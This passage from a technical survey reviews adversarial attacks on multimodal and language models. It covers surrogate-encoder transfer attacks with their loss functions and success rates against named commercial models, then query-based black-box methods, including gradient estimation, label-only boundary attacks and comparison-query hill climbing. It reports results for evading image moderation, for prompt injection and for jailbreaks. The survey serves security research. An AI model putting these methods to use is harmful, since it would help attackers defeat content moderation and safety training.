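If the private parts are unrelated and equally large, averaging M surrogates shrinks the private part by a factor of √M and leaves s unchanged. Three surrogates would leave 58% of the private part, and nine would leave a third. In practice the gain is smaller, because encoders with similar designs and training data share some quirks. Jia and colleagues therefore combined three CLIP encoders with two of other kinds: DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, and the vision encoder of InternVL3-1B, a small open model that handles both images and text.

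Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested M-Attack, a method from 2025, on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. It succeeded on 23%, 49% and 27% of images, respectively, with an ensemble of three CLIP encoders as surrogates, but on only 2%, 1% and 2% with one of the smaller encoders alone. Oldewage and colleagues' poor results with one surrogate are therefore weak evidence of how well an attack with several would work.

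M-Attack's own contribution was random cropping. In each round, the attacker cuts a random piece out of the altered image, enlarges it, and matches it to the target. A pattern that works only at one position and scale would fail if the closed model resized the picture or cut it into tiles. Random cropping makes such patterns fail during the search too, so the search favors patterns that work across positions and scales.

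Patch-level matching deals with lost detail. Modern vision encoders divide a picture into small squares, called patches, and produce a vector for each, plus one vector that summarises the whole. Matching only the summary may convey "animals indoors" and nothing more specific. FOA-Attack, an earlier method by Jia and others, also groups the patch vectors of each image into clusters and pairs the clusters by optimal transport:

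minimise Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ · cᵢⱼ, where cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Pᵢⱼ is the share of the altered image's cluster aᵢ that goes to the target image's cluster bⱼ, and all clusters have equal weight. Suppose a₁ is at distance 0.2 from b₁ and 0.9 from b₂, while a₂ is at distance 0.3 from b₁ and 0.4 from b₂. Nearest-neighbour matching would pair both with b₁ and ignore b₂. Optimal transport pairs a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, for an average distance of 0.3, so every target cluster has a counterpart. The attacker then changes the pixels to bring the paired clusters closer together.

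Yuan and colleagues tried to directly remove the part of the gradient that is private to the substitute model. They thought it lay mostly in very fine pixel patterns, so they weakened those patterns in the gradient before each step. Together with a new way of matching patches, this raised the success rate on Claude Opus 4.6 from 65% for the best earlier method to 77%, and on GPT-5.4 from 38% to 45%.

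### How O-Attack chooses its layers

The largest improvement came from *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026). Most earlier attacks compared images only at the encoder's final layer. Nie and colleagues suspected that this favours solutions specific to the surrogate, so they searched for other useful layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of whether two networks arrange the same inputs in the same way.

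To compute it, a researcher passes n inputs through both networks, puts the resulting vectors in the rows of two tables X and Y, and subtracts from each column its average. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F)

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Rotating or uniformly rescaling either latent space does not change it, and the two spaces may have different numbers of dimensions.

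With one-dimensional latent spaces, the formula reduces to (Σxy)² / (Σx² · Σy²). The table shows the values that four hypothetical encoders of this kind give to four pictures.

| | Dog | Wolf | Car | Lorry | CKA with encoder A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Encoder B | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 | 1 |
| Encoder C | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Encoder D | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

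Encoder B uses different numbers from A but separates animals from vehicles in the same way, so its CKA with A is 1. Encoder D groups the dog with the car and the wolf with the lorry, so its grouping has nothing in common with A's.

Nie and colleagues ran 1,000 captioned photographs through two CLIP models and two open multimodal models, LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL-3.5, and compared the last five layers of each. Image and text representations agreed across a block of late layers, sometimes more closely than at the final layer. The larger CLIP model and InternVL-3.5 were also most alike at layers before the final one. An attack confined to the final layer therefore misses some of the structure the models share.

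This is direct evidence of shared structure, but only between open models. Computing CKA requires the latent vectors of both networks, so outsiders cannot compute it for GPT-5.4 or Claude. The CKA result also describes how networks arrange ordinary photographs, while the doubt about transfer concerns altered ones. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that a high CKA does not by itself mean that an attack will transfer.

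### Dropout and the variance penalty

O-Attack matches the altered image to the target at the last 15 image layers of a large CLIP encoder and the last 4 of two smaller ones. It also pulls the image towards captions of the target and away from captions of the source, using the last few text layers. Nie and colleagues left out the early layers because images and text are not yet aligned there, so matching those layers would only add noise.

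The second technique is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the surrogates in every round. The attacker draws each round's dropout rate at random between zero and a cap. Over the 300 rounds, the cap rises from 10% to 15% for the large encoder and from 5% to 10% for the small ones. The attacker therefore never uses exactly the same network twice, which works a little like having many more surrogates.

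The third is a penalty on uneven success. In each round, the attacker scores the altered image on 3 surrogates with 10 random crops each, which gives 30 scores, and minimises

L = −μᵥ + λᵥ · σᵥ² + α · (−μₜ + λₜ · σₜ²)

Here μ is the mean of the scores and σ² is their variance. The subscript v marks similarity to the target image, and t marks the preference for the target's captions over the source's. The constants λᵥ, λₜ and α set the weights.

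Suppose one perturbation scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 on three surrogates, and another scores 0.5 on each. Both have a mean of 0.5, but the first has a variance of 0.08 and the second has none, so the attacker prefers the second. Nie and colleagues give a reason for this preference. If a target model behaves like a reweighted mixture of the surrogates, its score is at least

μ − √κ · σ

where κ measures how far the weights depart from equal ones. For κ = 1, this guarantees 0.22 for the first perturbation and 0.5 for the second. Nobody outside the company can check whether a closed model does behave like such a mixture, so the formula explains why the penalty might help without proving that it will.

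Removing dropout lowered average success on six commercial models from 81% to 71%, and removing the captions lowered it to 64%. The gain from dropout depended heavily on the schedule for the cap. Three other schedules gave only 73% to 76%, and Nie and colleagues kept the schedule that did best against the commercial models. O-Attack sends no queries to the target while it builds an image, but its settings seem to have been chosen partly from earlier results on the targets.

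### Results on ten frontier models

Nie and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs towards 1,000 randomly chosen targets, changing each pixel by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Tan and colleagues used a slightly lower limit of 12. The three methods in the table used the same surrogates, all CLIP encoders.

| Target model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 35.0% | 77.2% |
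| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 50.2% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 48.3% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 37.6% | 50.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9% | 41.4% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5% | 52.2% | 79.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 23.9% | 37.6% | 64.6% |
| GLM-4.6V | 52.2% | 58.1% | 84.7% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 31.1% | 40.6% | 62.3% |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 17.0% | 26.5% | 70.6% |
| Average | 36.2% | 44.0% | 77.1% |

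Several of these models have open weights, but they did not inflate the average. O-Attack averaged 81% on the first four, which are proprietary. (The Grok version is uncertain because the paper's appendix lists Grok 4.1 Fast instead.) All three methods used the same surrogates, so M-Attack's low rates in the table reflected the method more than any difference between open and closed encoders.

The researchers had each target model describe both the altered image and the target image. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores above 0.5 as successes. The scoring instructions assigned 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions that had the same subject but lacked some details, so partial matches could pass. When the researchers altered an image of a toy fire engine so that models would describe geese on water, several models described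 geese or ducks beside a colourful dock or boat. Stricter thresholds lowered the success rate, and at the strictest it fell almost to zero for many models. Still, making a model describe geese in a picture of a toy fire engine is a partial success for the attacker, even if the description retains traces of the original image.

Smaller changes to the picture succeed less often. On six of the models, average success fell from 81% with a limit of 16 to 67% with 12 and 48% with 8. With a limit of 8, it was 52% for GPT-5.4 but only 25% for Kimi K2.5. Some models' responses also indicated that something was wrong. Seed 2.0, a ByteDance model, described one altered picture as "distorted, glitched", but still reported the boats that the attacker had put there.

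Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort and found that more reasoning did not consistently lower the attack success rate. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded on 64% of images with no reasoning and 70% with high effort. Yuan and colleagues found almost no difference between the ordinary and reasoning versions of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They attribute this to the attack corrupting the visual evidence before reasoning begins. That seems plausible, but the models were only describing a picture, and they might have doubted it more if the prompt had told them to look for tampering.

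### Newer models

IAU-FOA, an October 2026 method from Jia and colleagues, improves on FOA-Attack in two main ways. It lets a cluster with no good counterpart in the target image go partly unmatched, since a forced match could exploit a coincidence in one surrogate. It also tests the altered picture in each round at five brightness levels, from a quarter to four times the original, with random shifts in colour balance. The brightness and colour changes mattered more. Without them, average success on six commercial models fell from 86% to 68%.

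Those figures come from 100 image pairs, which the researchers also used to choose their settings. On the full set of 1,000 pairs, the average was 75%, with 67% on GPT-5.4, 70% on GPT-5.5 and 82% on Claude Opus 4.8. In August 2026 they tested five newer models with the same 1,000 pairs. This is a fairer test, because they had not tuned the method on these models:

- GPT-5.6 Luna: 56%
- GPT-5.6 Terra: 60%
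- GPT-5.6 Sol: 61%
- Claude Opus 5: 76%
- Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81%

The average was 67%, against 45% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

Shahgir and colleagues tested still newer models in November 2026. They trained a small network, SPARK, on 50,400 pairs of images to produce a perturbation directly, then refined the perturbation with PRAF-Attack. This gradient method, from *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), matches selected intermediate layers as well as the final one. The combined attack succeeded on 37% of images against GPT-6.1 Sol, 51% against Gemini 4 Argon and 72% against Claude Opus 5.5.

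| Attack | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-Attack | GPT-5.4: 77% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 82% | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 81% |
| IAU-FOA | GPT-5.5: 70% | Claude Opus 4.8: 82% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 78% |
| IAU-FOA, August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 61% | Claude Opus 5: 76% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81% |
| SPARK with PRAF-Attack | GPT-6.1 Sol: 37% | Claude Opus 5.5: 72% | Gemini 4 Argon: 51% |

The steady improvement that appears in the table, especially in OpenAI's models, may partly reflect differences between the tests. Only the two IAU-FOA rows use the same attack, images and judge. Between those rows, the attack's success rate fell by 8 points on GPT and 7 on Claude but rose by 4 on Gemini. Shahgir and colleagues used different photographs and a different judge, which can matter a lot. When they switched to another collection of photographs, success on GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 37% to 17%.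 Nobody seems to have published a test of O-Attack on these newest models.

SPARK also reduces the computation an attack needs. On its own, without any gradients during the attack, it fooled six open models on 53% of images, compared with 62% for PRAF-Attack, using about a 150th of the computation. O-Attack needs about four minutes per image on one consumer graphics card. Shahgir and colleagues present perturbations that take little computation partly as a defence, since people could use them to stop AI systems from reading their photographs or solving visual puzzles meant for humans.

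Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) argue in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* that matching the surrogates' latent vectors is not enough by itself. Encoders attend to different parts of the same picture, so an attack may alter parts that the target model gives little weight. They covered parts of each image, recorded how an open multimodal model's description changed, and concentrated the perturbation on the parts that affected it. They report success rates of up to 93% across GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for attacks made without querying those models. Their method still computes its gradients on surrogates, so it is more a refinement of the substitute view than an argument against it.

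### Cleaning the image first

A provider's hidden preprocessing might still destroy a finely tuned perturbation. Jia and colleagues tested this by cleaning the altered images in six ways before sending them to the six commercial models. The table gives average success on the 100 image pairs.

| Cleaning step | IAU-FOA success |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 80% |
| Reduction to 4 bits per colour | 78% |
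| Smoothing by total variation | 74% |
| ComDefend, a learned compression network | 62% |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 pixels | 61% |
| DISCO, a learned purification network | 59% |

Ordinary compression hardly helped, and more than half of the attacks still worked against the best defence. This weakens the case for relying on preprocessing the attacker doesn't know about, at least when it consists of routine operations. The attacker had not designed the perturbation for any particular cleaning step, but training it to survive changes in brightness and colour may have made it more robust to other changes too. An attacker who knew about the median filter could probably include it in the search.

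### Systems built on a public encoder

The attacker's task is easier when the target system uses an encoder that anyone can download. Many few-shot systems do, because training a good encoder is expensive. LeFCert, the certified few-shot classifier built on CLIP, is one example. The operator may keep the support set and the final classifier secret, but the attacker has the exact encoder f and its Jacobian, so the attack on the encoder doesn't have to transfer from a substitute model.

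What remains hidden is often unimportant. Suppose that, in latent space, a target image lies closer to class B's prototype than to class A's by a margin m. If the altered image ends up within a distance r of the target image, each of its distances to the prototypes differs from the target image's by at most r. The system will therefore assign it to B whenever

2r < m

In the earlier example with prototypes at (2, 2) and (7, 2), a target image at (6, 2) is 4 away from A and 1 away from B, so m is 3. Any altered image that lands within 1.5 of the target is assigned to B. The attacker does not need to know where the prototypes are, since an ordinary photograph of class B usually lies well inside B's region.

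An attacker who doesn't even know what the system is for can use a task-agnostic attack, which pushes the picture away from its own original vector:

maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The search must start from random noise, because at δ = 0 the distance is zero and the gradient gives no direction. The same altered picture may disrupt a classifier, an image search and a content filter that share the encoder, though the attacker cannot choose which wrong answer each one gives.

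Few-shot anomaly detection shows how much the final stage can still matter. A factory might photograph a few flawless parts, encode them with DINOv2, and store all their patch vectors in a bank. For a new part with patch vectors vₚ, a typical detector computes

score = maxₚ min_b d(vₚ, b)

where b runs over the bank. This is the distance from the strangest patch to its nearest flawless counterpart, and a high score means a defect. To cause a false alarm, an attacker has to push just one patch away from the bank. To hide a scratch, they have to bring every suspicious patch close to it, which is harder but still possible with the encoder's gradients and a photograph of a good part. A deepfake detector that puts a small classifier on a public encoder has a similar weakness, since an attacker can pull a fake picture's vector towards that of a genuine photograph.

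Tests on open models suggest that attacks transfer better to models that resemble the surrogate, even when the encoders are not identical. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that disrupts the matching of pictures with captions. Perturbations built on one CLIP encoder worked about 84% of the time on another CLIP encoder with a different architecture. On ALBEF, which learns to combine images and text differently, they worked 32% of the time when the task was to find the caption and 50% when it was to find the picture. Similarly, O-Attack, which used only CLIP surrogates, did best on LLaVA-v1.6 (95.5%), whose encoder is also a CLIP model, and worst on Seed 2.0 (49%) among 24 models.

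A test by Oldewage and colleagues with the FiLM layers switched off suggests that operators can recover some protection by modifying the public encoder. However, their attack was tailored to the adaptation step, and attacks that match latent vectors may be less affected by such changes.

The 2026 tests on commercial models also involved only evasion. An attacker could use the same method to make images for a swap attack on a support set. If the encoder is public, these images would shift the prototypes as calculated earlier. The success rates above suggest that the attack is also feasible against a closed encoder, but they do not measure how much damage it would do.

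### Misdescription and forbidden text

One objection is that making a model misdescribe a picture is much easier than making it produce text it has learned to refuse. In a misdescription attack, the language model works normally and describes what the latent vectors represent. To obtain instructions for a weapon, an attacker would also have to overcome the model's refusal training. A vision encoder such as CLIP has no refusal training, so its gradients contain no information about how to overcome the language model's. Image jailbreaks have also mostly failed to transfer between models. A 77% success rate at getting butterflies described as cats is therefore little evidence about jailbreaks.

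The objection is right about jailbreaks, but misdescribing a picture can itself be a safety failure. Nie and colleagues tested this with UnsafeBench, a collection of pictures for evaluating content moderation. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether each picture contained a given type of unsafe content (illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content). The attack reduced the share of unsafe pictures detected from 76% to 9% for GPT-5.5 and from 66% to 1% for Claude Opus 4.8. The models described some violent scenes as people walking near a wall or as a decorated kitchen.

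The attack also worked on questions the attacker had not prepared for. Across six commercial models, average accuracy on questions about 300 ordinary photographs fell from 61% to 16%. This result is less impressive than the moderation result, because any perturbation that hides the original picture would lower accuracy, but it shows that the effect is not limited to caption requests.

A platform might respond by using a second model to check the first. If two models each missed 80% of the altered pictures independently, both would miss 64%. But an attack that exploits structure shared by many encoders makes their errors less independent. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, a single altered picture misled six commercial models. The second model would then catch fewer of the altered pictures than its separate error rate suggests.

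## The view that the model's answers are enough for an attacker

An attack built on surrogates needs the target model only once, to receive the finished image. An attacker who can send many requests has another option, which is to change the input a little, look at the answer, keep the change if it helped, and repeat. On this view, hiding the latent space protects little even where no good surrogate exists, because the target model's own answers show which changes work. (Outsiders can also use answers to reconstruct parts of a model, but the attacks described here do not depend on that.)

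The number of queries an attacker needs depends mainly on how much each answer reveals. Researchers developed most of the methods on image classifiers between 2017 and 2020 and have since adapted them to language models.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

If the target model returns a probability for every class, the attacker can compute the loss L for any image and measure its gradient one pixel value at a time. They raise the value slightly and query the model, lower it slightly and query again, then divide the difference in loss by the distance between the two values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so one gradient takes 301,056 queries. Projected gradient descent may need hundreds of gradients.

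Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, made the same calculation for a classifier with larger images, where estimating one gradient would take 536,406 queries. They avoided making that many by updating a few pixel values at a time, starting with those that seemed most important.

Random directions save more. The attacker draws a vector u that contains one random number for every pixel value, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They then move the whole image a short distance μ along u and against it:

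g = [L(x + μu) − L(x − μu)] / (2μ) · u

Over such a short distance the loss is nearly a straight line, so L(x ± μu) ≈ L(x) ± μ · uᵀ∇L. Substituting this into the formula cancels L(x) and leaves

g ≈ (uᵀ∇L) · u = (u uᵀ) ∇L

The entries of u are independent and have variance 1, so over many draws u uᵀ averages to the identity matrix and g averages to ∇L. Two queries therefore give an unbiased estimate of all 150,528 entries of ∇L.

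Suppose an image had only two values and the true gradient were (3, 1). The direction (1, −1) gives a slope of 3 − 1 = 2 and an estimate of (2, −2). The direction (1, 1) gives a slope of 4 and an estimate of (4, 4). The average of the two estimates is (3, 1), which matches the true gradient exactly because the directions are at right angles. A few random directions in a large space give a much rougher estimate.

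Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, show how rough. The expected squared error grows with the number of dimensions d and shrinks with the number b of directions that the attacker averages. For normally distributed directions it is

(d + 1)/b · ‖∇L‖²

With 50 directions, which require 100 queries, the squared error of the gradient estimate for the 224 by 224 image is about 3,000 times the squared length of the true gradient. The estimate is almost at right angles to the true gradient, with a cosine of about 0.018 between them.

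The estimate is still good enough for an attack. A short step along it raises the loss about 1.8% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient, but the estimate takes 100 queries instead of 301,056, so the attacker raises the loss about 55 times as much per query.

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used this estimate in projected gradient descent. They tried to make an ImageNet classifier give a randomly chosen wrong label while changing each pixel by at most 13 on the 0 to 255 scale. They repeated the test with less informative answers from the classifier, adapting the method each time.

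| What the answer contains | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the model returned full probabilities, a whole attack took about 2% of the queries needed to estimate one gradient pixel by pixel. The researchers also made Google's image-recognition service return a label of their choice, although it gave scores for at most ten labels, with no explanation of what the scores meant.

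### Searching in fewer dimensions

Choosing the random directions more cleverly has limited value. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) shows that ordinary random directions of fixed length already achieve the smallest possible variance for a two-point estimate. Reducing the dimension d saves more queries.

An attacker can, for example, design the perturbation at 28 by 28 pixels and enlarge it to fit the image. The search then covers 2,352 values instead of 150,528. Estimating the gradient one value at a time takes 4,704 queries, and 50 random directions give a cosine of about 0.14 instead of 0.018. The enlarged perturbation is always smooth, so the attacker cannot use fine patterns.

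*AutoZOOM* (2018) enlarged its perturbations in this way or with a learned decoder. It needed at least 93% fewer queries than ZOO to find a first successful image, with a similar success rate. *Prior Convictions* (2018) showed that the best attacks of the time were optimal in one sense, and improved on them by adding prior knowledge about gradients to the search.

The two-point estimate also works on newer models that accept images, if they return the numbers it needs. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (Guan, Jin and Wang, 2026) used it to jailbreak three open models, meaning to get them to produce text they had been trained to refuse. With up to 50,000 runs of the model and no limit on the pixel changes, the attack succeeded on 83% of test requests for InstructBLIP, 73% for LLaVA and 60% for MiniGPT-4.

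On MiniGPT-4, an attack using estimated gradients did between 23 points worse and 16 points better than an earlier attack using true gradients, depending on the type of request and the limit on pixel changes. This seems to be better than usual for a black-box attack. *PDA* (2026), a study of a defence for such models, found that they stayed more accurate under black-box attacks with a limited number of queries than under strong white-box attacks.

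Guan and colleagues' method also requires the probability that the model assigns to a text the attacker chooses. An interface that returns only text does not provide this probability.

These figures are all for evasion, and poisoning a few-shot model by the same method would take far more queries. To alter five support images, the attacker would have to search over 752,640 values, and each measurement of the loss would require the model's answers for the attacker's whole seed query set. If that set has 50 images and each request holds one image, testing a single random direction would take 100 queries instead of two.

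### A commercial model that returns probabilities

Companies that sell chatbots can stop returning probabilities without losing much, but for some other products, the probability is what the customer pays for. TypeSafe's closed model Jev takes a text and a question about it and returns a probability, one of several options, or a level on a scale. Other software acts on the answer, for instance by blocking a prompt.

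In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked version jev-1.13.0 in October 2026. They did not estimate a gradient, since text changes in whole characters and words. In most of their attacks, a separate language model proposed 24 edits per round. The researchers sent each edited text to Jev, measured how far the answer had moved from the correct one, and gave the results to the language model for the next round. They allowed 64 to 1,024 queries per question, depending on the type of edit.

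The attacks flipped 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions. When the researchers simply repeated an unchanged request, the answer was wrong 0.17% of the time. Success varied widely with the type of edit:

- Replacing words with synonyms flipped 9.1% of decisions, and successful attacks took a median of 109 queries.
- Changing characters inside words flipped 24.1%, with a median of 578 queries.
- Inserting a flawed argument for a wrong answer flipped 77.2%.
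- Inserting a command to return a particular wrong answer flipped 92.0%.

Successful attacks that inserted arguments or commands took a median of 24 queries, or one round. Jev's answers still helped the attacker choose among the edits. On a sample of 465 cases, one untested edit flipped 13.1% of decisions and the full search flipped 43.2%. Part of that gain comes from making more attempts, and the experiment does not separate this from the value of the feedback.

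An edit may also change which answer is correct, in which case the model has not made a mistake. Language models checked every edited text for this and rejected 28%. The check mattered most for attacks that added an almost correct option to the list. Without the check, their success rate would have been 38% instead of 8%.

### When the answer is only a label

With bare labels, an attacker cannot start from the original image and climb, because small changes leave the label as it was. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, worked in the opposite direction. Their Boundary Attack starts with an image that already gets the wrong label and makes it look more and more like the original. To pass off a photograph of a dog as a cat, the attacker proceeds as follows:

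1. Start from a real photograph of a cat.
2. Take a small random step that leaves the distance to the dog photograph unchanged, and query.
3. If the label is still "cat", take a small step towards the dog photograph and query again.
4. Keep the new image if the label is still "cat", and otherwise go back.
5. Adjust the step size so that about half of the sideways steps keep the label.
6. Repeat until no step brings the image closer to the dog.

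The result looks like the dog but lies just inside the region the model labels "cat". On three ImageNet classifiers, in tests where any wrong label counted as a success, the final changes to the images were smaller than those of one well-known white-box attack and larger than those of another. Brendel and colleagues also used the method on two commercial services that recognised brands and celebrities.

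The Boundary Attack needs many queries, partly because it discards every step that loses the label. Those failures contain information too, and Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used it. At an image x on the boundary, they queried B random directions a small distance δ away and computed

direction = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu) · u

Here φ is 1 if the attacker gets the desired label and −1 otherwise. In the earlier example, with a gradient of (3, 1), both directions lead uphill, so φ is 1 for both and the average is (1, 0). This is 18 degrees away from the gradient's direction, because a label gives the sign of each slope but not its size.

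The attacker then takes a step in the estimated direction and returns to the boundary by binary search, repeatedly halving the interval between the new image and the original. Ten labels locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between the two images. The direction can be estimated only close to the boundary, because elsewhere small steps in every direction get the same label.

Later attacks combined this with a smaller search space. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, describes one such attack, QEBA, which queries only smooth patterns or patterns that are common in real images. It needs far fewer queries than a search over all pixel values.

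### When the answer is only text

An attacker can use a chatbot's reply to a yes-or-no question as a label, but can't see small improvements that way. *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, October 2025) describes a way to get a finer signal.

The researchers first asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 100, but this failed. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model whose internal scores they could check, mostly answered 0, 5 or 95, even while its internal score was changing gradually. It worked better to ask the model which of two nearly identical images was less likely to contain a dog, and its choices agreed with its internal scores on average. It sometimes chose the image that was worse for the attack, but only when the difference was small. More often it rejected a real improvement, which slowed the attack without misdirecting it.

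The attack is a form of hill climbing. The attacker makes a random change to the current candidate, asks the target model which version is closer to the goal, keeps the version the model picks, and repeats. For images, the change alters a square of pixels. For text, it replaces some tokens in a string added to the prompt.

In the image test, Zhang and colleagues used 57 photographs, allowed 1,000 queries for each, and let every pixel change by up to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, twice the limit in the main O-Attack test. An attack succeeded if the model denied that the picture showed its real subject, which is easier than making the model describe a chosen target. The table also gives results for images built on three CLIP surrogates, used both without queries and as a starting point for the search.

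| Target model | Log-probabilities | Text only | Surrogates only | Surrogates, then text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 51% | 93% | 95% |
| GPT-5 mini | not available | 35% | 72% | 81% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | not available | 46% | 35% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | not available | 14% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4 | not available | 26% | 32% | 65% |

The text-only attack worked on all five models, so an attacker doesn't need a surrogate. But it did better than the surrogate-based attack on only one of them. Combining the two methods worked best on every model, and on Claude Opus 4 it doubled the success rate of either method alone. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) had also found that a combination worked best against image classifiers, where surrogates gave the query-based search better starting points.

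Text attacks did better. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document that the model is processing for someone else. The researchers tested 56 such cases and counted an attack as successful when the model followed the hidden instructions. The search raised the success rate from 23% to 75% on GPT-4o and from 27% to 62.5% on Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The jailbreak experiments used 50 harmful requests and at most 200 queries for each. The success rate rose from 0% to 100% on Claude Sonnet 3.5, with an average of 12.5 queries, and from 0% to 40% on Claude Sonnet 4, with an average of 79. These attacks started from text that earlier researchers had designed by hand. With a random start, the success rate on Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 78%.

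Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack in this way because they compare candidates more reliably. The image results for Qwen support this, as the success rate rose with model size, from 5% to 21% to 47%. The smallest model always picked the first image, whatever the order. But among the closed models, Claude Haiku 3.5 was more vulnerable than Claude Opus 4, and GPT-4o mini was more vulnerable than GPT-5 mini. All of these models are more than a year old, so the results may not apply to current ones.

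### A learned attacker

The attacks described so far start from scratch on each input. An attacker can instead use queries in advance to train a network to propose changes that work on a particular target. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) did this with reinforcement learning, which trains a network by rewarding successful outputs.

Their attacking network is built on BERT, an older and fairly small language model. It turns a text x into an altered text x′ by replacing a few tokens. The reward is the drop in the target's confidence C in the correct label y:

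r = C(y | x) − C(y | x′)

If A(x′ | x) is the probability that the attacking network gives to its own edit, a batch of b texts changes the network's weights in the direction

(1/b) · Σ r · ∇ log A(x′ | x)

This makes high-reward edits more likely. The gradient passes only through the attacker's own network, and the attacker gets only the number r from the target.

To attack a new text, the program removes one token at a time to find the three that affect the target's confidence most. It then tries up to 40 replacements in each position and keeps the ones that lower the confidence most.

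The targets were BERT classifiers for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The table shows the results on SNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs.

| Attack | Feedback | Accuracy after attack | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ATTACK | Probabilities | 2.0% | 13 |
| The same network without training | Probabilities | 5.7% | 18 |
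| TextFooler, a synonym attack | Probabilities | 4.0% | 60 |
| Four label-only attacks | Labels | 1.3% | 1,000 |

On the two test sets of MNLI, a similar collection, RL-ATTACK reduced accuracy to 0.9% and 0.8%, with an average of 15 and 16 queries respectively. Training accounted for little of this drop, since the untrained network already reduced accuracy to between 2% and 6% by trying replacements and checking the probabilities.

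The query counts also leave out the queries used in training. The researchers do not consider these a serious concern, because they trained against inexpensive models on their own computers. Someone attacking a closed model would have to pay for these queries or train on a surrogate. Some of the counted errors may also not have been real errors, because three new words in a short sentence can easily change the correct answer. The study measured how similar the texts were but did not report a check of the labels like the one for Jev.

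The method was much less effective at jailbreaking a recent chatbot, GPT-5.4-mini, than the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. The researchers trained the attacker against Llama Guard 4, an open safety classifier used as a surrogate, and then attacked both chatbots with harmful requests. Llama Guard rated 12% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's responses as safe, and OpenAI's moderation tool rated 42% as safe. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 93% and 84%, and training the attacker had lowered them by only 5 and 0.4 percentage points.

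### Withholding or blurring the scores

Providers can defend against these attacks in several ways, starting by withholding probabilities. Ilyas and colleagues' results suggest that this is effective for images, since hiding all scores multiplied the median number of queries by more than 200. The comparison method has reduced the disadvantage of attacking without scores but has not eliminated it. On GPT-4o mini, its success rate on images fell from 88% to 51% without log-probabilities.

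For text, the same study found that withholding log-probabilities gave almost no protection. Prompt injections against GPT-4o mini succeeded 86% of the time with log-probabilities and 87.5% without them. Jailbreaks against GPT-4.1 mini succeeded 56% of the time with log-probabilities and 98% without them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the log-probability attack triggers the model's defences more often because it pushes the model towards an agreeable opening, whereas the other attack asks it to compare two prompts.

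A model that refuses to make the comparison gives the attacker no signal for improving the attack. GPT-4o mini refused consistently in the jailbreak tests. Providers could train other models to do the same, but people also have ordinary reasons to ask which of two texts or images fits a description better.

A defender can also make the answers slightly random. If each reported score has random noise with standard deviation σ, the slope measured by a two-point estimate has an error of σ/(√2 · μ), which becomes very large when the test step μ is small. Brendel and colleagues expected such noise to severely hamper score-based attacks. But the attacker can reduce the error by taking larger test steps or averaging repeated queries, though halving it by averaging takes four times as many queries. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts HopSkipJumpAttack to classifiers whose labels are random. Noise therefore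 seems more likely to increase the number of queries an attack needs than to prevent it.

### Rate limits and prices

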